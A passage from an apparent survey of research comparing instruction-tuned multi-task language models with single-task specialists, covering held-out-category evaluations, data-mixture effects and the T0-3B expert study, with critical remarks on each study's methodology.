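With no examples in the prompt, the model's average score was 56.4 on fully held-out categories, 38.3 on partly held-out ones and 45.0 on seen tasks. These differences mostly reflect how easy it is to score well in each category. For example, a model can get a high ROUGE-L score for grammar correction by copying the sentence almost unchanged. Question answering and summarisation are the only categories tested at two levels, and in both the model did much better on tasks it had trained on. This comparison is rough because the seen and unseen tasks use different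 datasets.

Comparing with the untuned model is more informative because it removes some of the differences in difficulty. Iyer and colleagues tested OPT on 15 of FLAN's datasets, 11 from fully held-out categories and 4 from partly held-out ones, before and after tuning. The next table averages the zero-shot accuracies by level.

| Model size | Level | Untuned | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
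| 30 billion | Fully held out | 38.0 | 57.9 | 19.9 |
| 30 billion | Partly held out | 42.4 | 68.9 | 26.5 |
| 175 billion | Fully held out | 38.7 | 62.2 | 23.5 |
| 175 billion | Partly held out | 45.8 | 75.6 | 29.8 |

Instruction tuning helped at both levels, but by about six points less when the whole category was held out. That difference is suggestive at best, because one side of the comparison has only four datasets.

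Iyer and colleagues also varied the number of tuning categories, using 4, 16, 64 or 93. Zero-shot scores improved with more categories on both fully and partly held-out tasks, as in FLAN. With five worked examples, scores were mixed but tended to fall with more categories. Scores on tasks the model had trained on stayed the same or dropped slightly. The smallest mixture already contained 673 tasks, which may have left little to gain.

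Adding 14 datasets with reasoning traces to the mixture raised the ROUGE-L score on two held-out reasoning tasks from 12.2 to 31.6. Performance also improved on several other held-out categories, including cause and effect and word analogy. The largest overall gain came when these datasets made up only 1% of the mixture.

Instruction tuning clearly hurt performance on one held-out task, MultiWoZ, which requires a model to track what a customer has asked for during a conversation. Given five worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter OPT scored 79.9 before tuning and 59.0 after.

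### How prompts change the gain

Some of these gains depend on the prompts used for the untuned model. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, Iyer and colleagues found that tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 57.0 to 95.0 when they averaged over a public collection of prompt templates. With the single prompt that OPT's developers had published, the score rose only from 82.9 to 83.3.

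On 14 standard tasks with the published prompts, instruction tuning raised the average score from 61.4 to 68.2 without worked examples. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the untuned model averaged 69.9 and the tuned model 70.3. Iyer and colleagues note that people had refined the published prompts for base models, while the template collections include poor ones. Instruction tuning made the model much less dependent on a good prompt, which helps anyone who types a plain request.

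Broad instruction tuning, like narrow tuning, can make a model dependent on a prompt format. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a model tuned on two worked examples per task scored 49.3 when the test prompt had two examples and 22.4 when it had only a definition. A model tuned on both definitions and examples scored 54.3 when the prompt had both and 42.1 when it had only a definition.

### Released chat models and their base versions

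The FLAN-era studies tuned their own models and chose which categories to hold out. Munjal and colleagues instead compared released instruction-tuned models with their base versions. Their eight pairs range from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters and come from open-weight families, because developers of closed models don't usually release the base version. The table gives results on GSM8K, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

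| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

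Without worked examples, the base version is ahead by 26 to 33 points in the five largest pairs. This gap may come from how the researchers collected the answers, rather than from instruction tuning damaging the models' arithmetic, which would contradict the FLAN result.

Munjal and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. For the base models, each attempt began with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens, so the attempts varied. They sampled the instruction-tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, so those attempts were probably almost identical. A model with a 10% chance on each attempt solves a question 88% of the time in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88), but only 10% of the time if the attempts are identical. The researchers left a test using the same sampling method for both groups to future work.

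Answer format also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, while a small separate model extracted the base models' answers from free text. The tuned models' scores seem to reflect a shared formatting or extraction problem. Four of them, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, all scored between 67 and 70, below a model with only 0.6 billion. With eight worked examples, the same four scored above 95, so they could evidently already do the arithmetic.

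The gap persisted on MedCalc, a benchmark of more than 1,000 clinical calculations. Without worked examples, base models led in six of eight pairs, by 6.78 points for Llama3-70B and 6.11 for Kimi-K2. With one example, they led in seven of eight. Varied attempts probably helped here too. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B got 93.33% of the diagnosis questions right but only 30.28% of the laboratory ones. Diagnostic scores tend to be small whole numbers, so 20 different guesses have a good chance of including the right one.

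Some MedCalc scores may also be wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores on six of the seven question types, which is very unlikely for two different models.

On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, instruction tuning raised Llama3-3B's score from 29.0 to 67.2, while Kimi-K2's barely changed. Scores also depended on the grading program. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 points with another.

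Unlike FLAN's evaluation, Munjal and colleagues' comparison didn't hold out any task category, and developers of chat models commonly include mathematics in their fine-tuning data. The results therefore show only how released pairs compare on a few tests, not how a model handles a kind of problem missing from its tuning. Munjal and colleagues make no claim about which part of instruction tuning caused the differences.

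Other comparisons of released models gave mixed results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested knowledge about real-world populations, compared base and instruction-tuned versions from families including Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The tuned version matched or beat the base version in every family, and on some tasks it scored above zero where the base version scored zero. In *ESGenius* (2025), a question set on sustainability, tuning did not consistently help without supporting documents. When the prompt included relevant documents, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B scored 79.93% and the base version 76.50%. The reported gains from adding documents imply that the tuned version scored lower than the base version without them.

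A model tuned on many task categories usually responds better than its base model to a plain instruction from an unfamiliar category, and more variety in the tuning data tends to help. This advantage depends on how the models are tested. Good prompts, worked examples or many varied attempts can shrink it and sometimes reverse it.

### Newer versions of the held-out test

A proper update of FLAN's experiment would tune newer models and leave out whole categories. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) comes close, and also tests intermediate degrees of exclusion. Like FLAN, it sorts tasks into 12 groups, and it uses an inference task as the target. One model trained on the target task and every group except inference. A second replaced the target with a related inference task, a third trained on no inference tasks, and a fourth trained only on tasks that require writing text. The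 similarity of the training tasks to the target consistently affected the scores. This fits the OPT-IML results, where partly held-out categories gained more than fully held-out ones.

Other recent studies use narrower tests. *ArgBench* (2026) covers five skills involved in analysing and writing arguments. It tunes open-weight models on every task except the target and uses a model trained on the target as the upper bound. Related argumentation tasks stay in the training data, so the test is closer to a partly held-out category than to FLAN's design. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025) is narrower still, leaving out one of four clinical datasets.

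*ArgInstruct* (2025) tuned Gemma-2-9B on 52,000 examples drawn from argumentation tasks, generated variations of those tasks and general instructions. The models tuned on the original argumentation tasks ranked highest on new questions from those tasks. The models tuned on all three sources had the best average rank across these new questions and unseen argumentation tasks.

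## Single-category models against one multi-task model

Holding out a category shows how much broad tuning adds to an untuned model, but not whether a specialist would still beat the broad model on the specialist's own category. To compare the two, researchers fine-tune them from the same starting point on the same pool of data, then give them the same test questions.

### Twenty-three mathematical tasks

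Mishra and colleagues ran this comparison on Līla, their collection of 133,815 mathematical questions from 20 existing datasets. They grouped the questions by branch of mathematics, complexity of wording, outside knowledge required and format, which produced 23 tasks in total. For example, the problem about Sara and Sally's pears counts as basic maths, as simple language, as needing no outside knowledge and as a question with a generated answer.

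The models are fine-tuned copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters pretrained on ordinary text and code. A separate copy was trained on each of the 23 tasks, and another, named Bhāskara, was trained on all of them together. The table shows how well the models solved problems by writing Python programs, which were then run. The scores are a form of F1 that gives partial credit when an output shares some words with the right answer. A "new dataset" here still belongs to a category seen in training. Dashes mark tasks with no new dataset to test on.

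| Task | Specialist, familiar data | Bhāskara, familiar data | Specialist, new dataset | Bhāskara, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic maths | 0.611 | 0.790 | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| Multiplication and division | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.194 | 0.395 |
| Number theory | 0.328 | 0.358 | 0.107 | 0.293 |
| Algebra | 0.348 | 0.473 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| Geometry | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.021 | 0.250 |
| Statistics | 0.839 | 0.947 | 0.034 | 0.164 |
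| Calculus | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.334 | 0.805 |
| Linear algebra | 0.809 | 0.808 | – | – |
| Advanced maths | 0.100 | 0.160 | – | – |
| No language | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.330 | 0.850 |
| Simple language | 0.363 | 0.433 | 0.292 | 0.384 |
| Complex language | 0.216 | 0.288 | 0.106 | 0.557 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.304 | 0.262 | 0.193 | 0.519 |
| Generated answer | 0.376 | 0.476 | 0.199 | 0.235 |
| Multiple choice | 0.652 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.888 |
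| Natural language inference | 0.212 | 0.893 | – | – |
| Reading comprehension | 0.295 | 0.264 | – | – |
| No outside knowledge | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.159 | 0.465 |
| Commonsense | 0.624 | 0.778 | 0.356 | 0.526 |
| Maths formulas | 0.454 | 0.599 | 0.382 | 0.404 |
| Science formulas | 0.239 | 0.181 | 0.021 | 0.250 |
| Computer science | 0.147 | 0.220 | 0.134 | 0.278 |
| Real-world knowledge | 0.100 | 0.160 | – | – |
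| Average | 0.394 | 0.480 | 0.238 | 0.448 |

Bhāskara outscored the single-category models on their own tasks in 19 of 23 comparisons on familiar data and 17 of 18 on new datasets. On familiar data, the single-category models scored higher only in linear algebra, fill-in-the-blank questions, reading comprehension and science formulas, by 0.001 to 0.058. On new datasets, they scored higher only in algebra, by 0.051 to 0.007, and neither model can really do those problems. When the models wrote answers directly instead of programs, Bhāskara scored higher in 18 of 23 comparisons on familiar data and 17 of 18 on new datasets, though at much lower scores.

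Natural language inference accounts for about a third of Bhāskara's average lead on familiar data. The specialist scored 0.212 on this task and Bhāskara scored 0.893. Without it, the average lead shrinks from 0.086 to 0.059. Bhāskara leads by less than 0.01 in geometry, calculus and questions without language.

The 23 comparisons are also not independent, because the four groupings sort the same questions. Each model has the same score on advanced maths as on real-world knowledge, so the two categories evidently contain the same questions. The scores grouped by dimension are covered later, with the effects of category boundaries on results.

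The overlap may have given Bhāskara an unfair advantage on the new datasets too. Mishra and colleagues split the datasets task by task, so a dataset set aside for one task could stay in the training data of another, and a model trained on all the tasks would then have seen it. Such leakage would help explain why Bhāskara scored much higher in calculus on the new dataset (0.805) than on familiar data (0.495). The new dataset doesn't look easier, since the calculus specialist did worse on it than on familiar data.

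Bhāskara had more training data, and more varied data, than any specialist, so its lead can't be attributed to variety alone. Mishra and colleagues also trained it further on the new datasets, where it had less of an advantage. With all the available data, its program score was 82.4, against 80.0 for a model that started from plain GPT-Neo. With 40% of the data, Bhāskara scored 70.3 against 75.2, and with 20% it scored 67.1 against 66.3.

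### Ten logic datasets

Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LogiGLUE*, made a similar comparison for logical reasoning. Their benchmark has 24 datasets, ten for fine-tuning and 14 for testing only, covering deduction, abduction and induction (here, drawing a general rule from particular cases). They started with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained a separate copy on each of the ten fine-tuning datasets and another, LogiT5, on all ten, with weighted sampling to compensate for the datasets' unequal sizes.

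The table gives each specialist's accuracy on its own dataset and its average over all ten. The last column is its average over the other nine, calculated from those two figures.

| Fine-tuned on | Reasoning | Training examples | Own dataset | All ten | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbductionRule-Animal | Abductive | 23,100 | 100.00 | 50.88 | 45.4 |
| Rulebert-Union | Deductive | 56,000 | 99.69 | 34.61 | 27.4 |
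| ProofWriter | Deductive | 69,814 | 99.42 | 23.42 | 15.0 |
| CLUTTR-Robust | Inductive | 10,100 | 97.22 | 50.17 | 44.9 |
| LogicNLI | Deductive | 16,000 | 82.60 | 31.49 | 25.8 |
| αNLI | Abductive | 169,654 | 78.26 | 44.00 | 40.2 |
| αARCT | Abductive | 2,420 | 72.31 | 45.02 | 42.0 |
| FOLIO | Deductive | 1,004 | 66.66 | 46.36 | 44.1 |
| ANLI | Deductive | 162,865 | 61.16 | 21.03 | 16.6 |
| LogiQA | Mixed | 7,376 | 37.94 | 43.32 | 43.9 |

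LogiT5 averages 80.88 over the ten datasets. Luo and colleagues correctly report that this is 30 to 60 points above each specialist's average, but each specialist trained on only one of the datasets, while LogiT5 trained on all ten. On their own datasets the specialists average 79.5, so sending every question to the right specialist would work almost as well as using LogiT5.

The ANLI, ProofWriter, LogicNLI and Rulebert-Union specialists do worst on the other datasets, and all four trained on at least 16,000 examples. The FOLIO specialist trained on only about 1,000 and averaged 44.1 on the other datasets, possibly because shorter fine-tuning leaves more of Flan-T5's earlier instruction tuning intact. The αNLI specialist is an exception, since it had the largest training set of all and still averaged 40.2. Flan-T5's scores on these ten datasets before this fine-tuning would show where specialising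 lowered performance and where it only failed to improve it, but Luo and colleagues compare the specialists only with LogiT5.

Their results for individual datasets suggest when joint training helps a model on a specialist's own ground.

| Dataset | Training examples | Specialist | LogiT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| αARCT | 2,420 | 72.31 | 77.22 |
| FOLIO | 1,004 | 66.66 | 74.02 |
| αNLI | 169,654 | 78.26 | 76.37 |
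| ANLI | 162,865 | 61.16 | 59.53 |

LogiT5 scores five to seven points higher than the dataset-specialised model where that model had little training data, and about two points lower where it had plenty. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model with few examples can benefit from skills learned on related datasets, while a model trained on a large dataset already learns most of what it needs there. Training LogiT5 further on each dataset separately raised its scores by only 0.4% on average.

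LogiT5 beat untuned Flan-T5 on nine of the 14 testing datasets and lost on five. Its largest gains came on datasets similar to its training data. After training on CLUTTR-Robust, it scored 100 on CLUTTR-Systematic, compared with 15.75 for Flan-T5. On an inductive test from bAbI, a set of synthetic question-answering tasks, it scored 12.90, compared with 56.49 for Flan-T5. No specialist models were tested on these datasets.

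### Gains and losses from the same mixture

Joint training can improve results on some datasets in a mixture and worsen them on others. *LogicBench* (2024), which introduces a test of 25 patterns of logical inference, also reports fine-tuning T5-large on four older logic datasets, with one model trained on each dataset and one on all four. Each model was trained for ten epochs (passes through the data).

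| T5-large trained on | LogiQA | FOLIO | LogicNLI | ReClor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset only | 16.8 | 69.6 | 82.3 | 35.4 | 51.0 |
| All four datasets | 21.8 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 42.8 | 54.2 |

The joint model gained 14.2 points on FOLIO and lost 14.1 on LogicNLI. Joint training had a similar effect on a T5-large model already trained on synthetic *LogicBench* problems. It raised the FOLIO score from 71.2 to 85.6 and lowered the LogicNLI score from 84.4 to 69.8, so the loss is probably not an accident of one training run.

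The FOLIO gain agrees with the result for small datasets in LogiGLUE, where FOLIO has about 1,000 training examples and LogicNLI has 16,000. The size of the LogicNLI loss is harder to explain, since LogiT5 lost only about two points on datasets ten times as large. The gain on LogiQA may not mean much, because its questions have four options and both scores, 16.8 and 21.8, are below the 25% that guessing would give.

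### Customer support and newer models

GPT-Neo and T5 are small, old models, and a larger one might learn many skills without them interfering with each other. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 13 newer models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The eight datasets come from customer support and include intent classification, summarising and deciding when to call a tool, so the study tests specialisation in general rather than reasoning. Four datasets are public and four belong to the company Dialpad. Classification is scored by exact match and the other tasks by ROUGE-1, which is like ROUGE-L but compares single words.

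The next table gives averages for five of the models, with each specialist tested on its own task.

| Model | Public: untuned | Public: specialists | Public: multi-task | Dialpad: untuned | Dialpad: specialists | Dialpad: multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31.7 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 19.6 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 31.8 | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 41.8 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
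| Qwen3-8B | 51.6 | 58.6 | 58.1 | 44.7 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |

On the public tasks, the specialists lead by an average of 1.2 points across all 13 models. On the Dialpad tasks, the two approaches are within 2.5 points for every model except Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the gap for that model comes from one task, labelling the outcome of a call, where the specialist scored 76.2 and the multi-task model 54.6. Both gave a valid label about 96% of the time, so the multi-task model had learned the format but was choosing the wrong labels.

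The specialist and the multi-task model both did worse than untuned Qwen3-8B at answering questions from a product knowledge base, scoring 39.6 and 39.8 against 49.0. The training set had only 200 simulated examples, and experts wrote the test questions. Scores also fell after tuning for every other listed model larger than 0.6 billion parameters.

The specialists did badly outside their own tasks, sometimes worse than the untuned model. The Qwen3-8B model specialised in chatbot responses scored 18.1 on question answering and 14.4 on summarising dialogues, while the untuned model scored 49.0 and 38.2. The specialists did less badly on related tasks. The Qwen3.5-9B model specialised in listing follow-up actions after a call scored 57.1 on summarising meetings, 4.7 points above the untuned model and ten below the model specialised in that task.

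Laskar and colleagues found a partial remedy that takes little compute. They averaged the parameters of each specialist equally with those of its untuned starting model. For Qwen3-4B, this raised scores by 14.8 points on the other public tasks and by 1.0 on the specialist's own task. The trade-off was worse for the smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B gained 2.0 points on the other tasks but lost 9.6 on its own Dialpad tasks.

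Work on reasoning models also shows that training on one task can help or interfere with others. In *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), training on mathematics improved coding, but learning many tasks at once kept the model from performing its best on all of them. Several specialists were each trained on a shared core of data plus extra material from one field, then merged by averaging their parameters. In *RARE* (2025), for three models, training on five medical datasets together matched or beat training on each one alone. In *Vero* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning on images, training on a single category again lowered some scores, while training on a mixture raised all of them.

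### The amount of data and the choice of tasks

A multi-task model usually differs from a specialist in the amount of training data and the number of training tasks, as well as in any written instructions. Līla and LogiGLUE change the amount of data and the number of tasks together. Training both models on the same number of examples removes the difference in the amount of data.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which need several facts combined) and critiques of a study's methods. They fine-tuned each model on 6,000 examples, split equally among one to six types, and tested it on a type missing from its training mixture. Because all the exercises came from the same papers, the types differ mainly in the task.

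For Qwen3-32B, the choice of types in the training mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on a missing type, and the number of types explained 11%. For Mistral-24B, the figures were 75% and 0.3%. Critiques hurt accuracy the most. Replacing an average type with critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points at every size of Qwen3. Training Qwen3-32B on all seven other types raised its multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, while a mixture that left out critiques and two other types raised it to 34%.

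Siboni and Rostami also show why results such as FLAN's, where scores rose as Wei and colleagues added task categories, can't prove that the number of tasks matters in itself. Suppose that accuracy on a target depends on the mixture like this:

accuracy = μ + Σ_S β_S z_S + γd.

Here z_S is 1 if task S is in the mixture and 0 if not, β_S is that task's own effect, d is the number of tasks in the mixture, and γ is a bonus for each additional task of any kind. Since d is the sum of the z_S, adding a constant to every β_S and subtracting it from γ leaves every prediction unchanged, so no experiment can separate a bonus for variety from the average effect of the tasks. If three tasks change the score by +6, +6 and −3 points, larger mixtures will do better on average, but the best mixture omits the harmful task.

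A model trained on a single type of exercise can beat one trained on a broad mixture when tested on a type that neither trained on. On the neuroscience papers, training on the best single type beat training on an equal mixture of all seven by 3.6 to 16.8 points, for both models and all three kinds of reasoning question. This comparison favours the specialists, because Siboni and Rostami picked each best type by its score on the target. They also ran each mixture only once, and an automatic check flagged degenerate text in three of the six specialists' outputs. On the remaining tasks, the specialists scored about five points lower than the equal mixture. On a smaller collection of cancer abstracts, the equal mixture won on two of the three targets.

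The experiment has two other limitations. An automatic rule, with no human judges, counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the one GPT-5-mini wrote. Narrow mixtures also contain more examples of each type, so which types were included and how many examples each had both changed at once. Siboni and Rostami cite Jung and Jung (2026), who trained models on every combination of five tasks and found that the best number of tasks grew with the amount of data.

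In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data and the mixture separately, with a pool of 309 tasks. Their method, TaskMixPGM, favours tasks that have much in common with the rest of the pool but avoids using the budget on near duplicates. It measures how much two tasks have in common by how well a model fine-tuned on one predicts the answers of the other. The table gives average scores for Qwen3.5-9B on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

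| Mixture | 25,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each task | 36.74 | 41.15 |
| Share proportional to dataset size | 36.96 | 41.31 |
| LESS: data chosen for each benchmark, one model per benchmark | 44.98 | 46.07 |
| TaskMixPGM: one mixture for all benchmarks | 48.17 | 51.66 |

Doubling the data under equal shares added 4.4 points, while changing the mixture at 25,000 examples added 11.4. The differences were much smaller on Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-7B, but the chosen mixture at 25,000 examples also beat equal shares at 50,000 on those models. The chosen mixture drew on 206 of the 309 tasks. LESS resembles a set of specialists because it selects data for one benchmark at a time. The single TaskMixPGM model beat LESS in all 36 combinations of model, budget and benchmark.

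A larger set of training tasks can also be of lower quality. *ArgInstruct* compares models tuned on the same number of examples. One was trained on 84 argumentation tasks from published datasets, and another on 52,445 tasks generated by a language model, with one example per task. On classification tasks that neither had seen, the first scored 0.65 and the second 0.52, against 0.45 for the untuned model. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 generated tasks and judged only 62.5% of the answers correct.

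### Written instructions

Instructions did not help in Līla. Mishra and colleagues report that their best instruction-tuned model scored 0.133, while their worst multi-task model without instructions scored 0.290. The 0.290 doesn't match the main table, where the multi-task model that writes answers directly averages 0.252. But 0.133 is well below both figures, and also below the 0.204 that the specialists average when they write answers directly.

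That seems to contradict the FLAN result, where instructions in the training data raised scores on held-out categories. But Līla's test questions come from tasks in the training data, and a model can usually recognise a sum without being told to calculate, so it needs the instruction less. FLAN was tested on whole categories it had not trained on, so the instruction was often the only description of the task. Līla also has only 44 instructions, one for each subset of its data, and GPT-Neo is smaller than any model that gained from tuning in the FLAN experiments.

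Mishra and colleagues also found that adding instructions to prompts had little effect. GPT-3's average went from 0.148 to 0.156 when the prompt had no worked examples, and from 0.396 to 0.390 when it had three.

The content of an instruction may matter less than its presence. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) cites Kung and Peng's (2023) finding that models trained with misleading task definitions generalised to new tasks about as well as models trained with correct ones. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a model trained on only the replies from about 1,000 examples. In direct comparisons, its answers beat those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The researchers suspected that the words "user" and "assistant" in the formatting markers were teaching the model its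 role, so they replaced them with the letters A and B. The model trained only on replies still won 41.8% of the time.

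## Single-task models that beat an instruction-tuned model

In most of the comparisons so far, the broad model did better than the specialist on questions from outside the specialist's category. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) found an exception in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*. They trained 296 models on one task each, and the best of them beat an instruction-tuned model on categories that neither had trained on.

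### 296 experts and T0-3B

The instruction-tuned model was T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter T5 that Sanh and colleagues tuned in 2021 on dozens of public datasets, with several prompts for each. Its training data covers eight categories, including sentiment, summarisation and multiple-choice questions. It is usually tested on 11 datasets from four other categories: language inference, sentence completion, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense (judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences).

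Jang and colleagues took 36 datasets that closely match T0's training data, with 296 prompts between them, and trained a separate model on each prompt. They call these models experts. Each one keeps T5's 3 billion parameters frozen and adds an adapter, a small extra network in every layer, with about 100 million parameters in total. If u is the vector that reaches a layer's feed-forward network (FFN) for a given token, the frozen model's layer outputs

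h = FFN(u) + u,

and the expert's layer outputs

h = FFN_adapter(u) + FFN(u) + u.

Training changes only the adapter. Each expert trained on at most 50,000 examples of a task with fixed answers, or 10,000 of a task that requires writing.

The next table gives the main results. The middle columns show the percentage of correct answers, where the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks written by many researchers. The last column averages several measures of similarity to a reference text. A dash means no score was reported.

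| Model | 11 unseen datasets | 13 BIG-bench tasks | 8 writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B | 51.43 | 46.84 | 37.98 |
| Expert trained on Cosmos QA | 54.63 | 48.13 | – |
| Expert trained on SAMSum | 42.28 | – | 44.81 |
| Expert chosen by automatic retrieval | 53.48 | – | 32.61 |
| Best expert for each dataset | 63.37 | – | 51.67 |
| T0-11B | 60.76 | 51.06 | – |

Cosmos QA consists of multiple-choice questions about short passages, and answering them takes common sense. T0 trained on Cosmos QA too, so training on other datasets seems to have weakened what it learned from Cosmos QA, at least on these tests. The adapters don't explain the result, because T5 still beat T0-3B, scoring 53.48, when Jang and colleagues updated all of its parameters on Cosmos QA instead.

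T0-11B, a larger version with 11 billion parameters, beat the Cosmos QA expert by about six points on the 11 datasets and three on BIG-bench. The researchers had no expert models of that size to compare it with. They acknowledge that even larger multi-task models may suffer less from interference between tasks.

### Picking the winner on the test data

Only seven of the 296 experts beat T0-3B on the 11 datasets. Four were trained on Cosmos QA, two on DREAM (questions about dialogues) and one on Social IQA. Choosing experts at random gave an average of 43.66, almost eight points below T0-3B, so a typical single-task model does worse than the instruction-tuned model, as is usually expected.

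Jang and colleagues also chose the winner by its score on the same 11 datasets. The best of 296 scores likely includes some luck and would probably be lower on fresh questions. However, luck can't be the whole explanation, because the Cosmos QA experts took the first four places with four different prompts.

The score of 63.37 is more susceptible to this problem because it uses the test answers to pick a different expert for each dataset. Each dataset is scored on 300 questions. If a model guesses on 300 two-option questions, its score has a standard deviation of 2.9 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 0.029), and the best of 296 independent guessers would score about 58 on average. The best expert on the word-sense test scored 58.90. The experts aren't independent, so luck probably adds less than this, but some of the 11.94-point lead over T0-3B must come from luck.

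In the full ranking, five experts trained on the dataset QuAIL and one trained on Social IQA also have the same average to eight decimal places, which is very unlikely for models trained on different data. The experts at the top of the list have distinct scores.

BIG-bench partly addresses the selection problem, because the researchers didn't use it to choose the Cosmos QA expert. The expert's lead there shrinks from 3.20 points to 1.29, and it wins only six of the 13 tasks, one of them by 0.04 points. It gains most on tasks such as Hindu mythology knowledge and code description. It loses all four tasks that most clearly require logical steps (logic grid puzzles, syllogisms, logical deduction and StrategyQA), averaging 41.4 on them against 45.7 for T0-3B. The BIG-bench result therefore supports the expert on average but is weak evidence about reasoning.

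### One category out of four

The 11 datasets fall into four categories of different sizes. Averaging the scores within each category shows where the expert's lead comes from.

| Category | Datasets | T0-3B | Cosmos QA expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 5 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Sentence completion | 3 | 62.4 | 76.8 |
| Coreference | 2 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| Word sense | 1 | 51.3 | 49.0 |
| All | 11 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
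| All except sentence completion | 8 | 47.3 | 46.3 |

The expert beats T0-3B on eight of 11 datasets but in only one of four categories, sentence completion. It wins four of the five language inference datasets by less than three points each but loses the fifth, RTE, by 11. Its lead in sentence completion is large enough to keep it ahead, 56.1 to 53.5, when the four categories are weighted equally. Without sentence completion, it trails T0-3B by a point.

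Several of these scores are close to what guessing would score. On the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing scores 33.3, T0-3B scored between 33.3 and 35.1 and the expert between 36.1 and 36.4. Both models scored about 50 on the word-sense test, which has two options. Small differences on these four datasets are weak evidence of which model reasons better.

T0-3B's weakness at continuing text also helps explain why single-task models can beat it. On HellaSwag's scene continuations it scored 27.18, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. The Cosmos QA expert scored 43.77, and the far larger, untuned GPT-3 scored 78.90. FLAN's tuning also helped little on tasks that resemble ordinary text continuation, so this may be a common weakness of instruction tuning.

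*Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated much of this experiment with a different kind of adapter and one expert for each of the 36 datasets. The best single expert scored 52.8 on the 11 datasets, against 51.6 for T0-3B. Without the three sentence-completion datasets, it scored 46.7 against 47.6, much as before. It also scored lower than T0-3B on BIG-bench Hard (32.3 against 34.9), but higher on a lighter selection of BIG-bench tasks (39.9 against 36.6). These results support the finding that a single-task model can beat T0-3B on average, though its advantage on the 11 datasets again depends on the three sentence-completion datasets.

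### Which training tasks transfer

Jang and colleagues conclude that the type of training task may matter more than the number of tasks. Multiple-choice question answering transferred best of the eight training categories. The three strongest datasets, Cosmos QA, Social IQA and DREAM, all require common sense. The researchers suggest that multiple-choice training helped because all 11 tests ask the model to choose an answer.

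The scores for different Cosmos QA prompts support this, but they also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the form of the task. Four prompts list the answer options and ask the model to write out the right one. Experts trained on these scored between 53.2 and 54.7. Experts trained on four other prompts, which list the options but ask for a letter, scored between 48.2 and 50.5. Those trained on the five prompts that give no options scored between 41.6 and 42.5, below the average for a random expert. All of these experts trained on the same dataset, yet the gap between the best and worst is about four times the winner's lead over T0-3B.

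The content of the training task also matters. Experts trained on SciQ, a set of science questions, never scored much above 50, even when their prompts listed options. To do well, an expert seems to need both a familiar kind of answer and a training task that exercises a similar skill.

A different expert, trained to summarise dialogues from SAMSum, did best on the eight writing tasks. It scored 44.81, which is 6.83 points above T0-3B. Jang and colleagues again chose the expert by its results on those tasks, and about three quarters of its lead comes from one test, imitating the style of tweets. On the 11 multiple-choice datasets, the same expert scored 9.15 points below T0-3B. No single expert did well on both kinds of test, so anyone replacing a broad model with specialists must first work out which one to use.

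### Choosing an expert automatically

Jang and colleagues built a simple system, Retrieval-of-Experts, to choose an expert for each new task. They stored 100 training examples for each expert as embeddings, vectors that place similar texts close together. Given a new task, they took 32 of its questions without the answers, found the stored example nearest to each, and ran the whole task with the expert whose examples came up most often.

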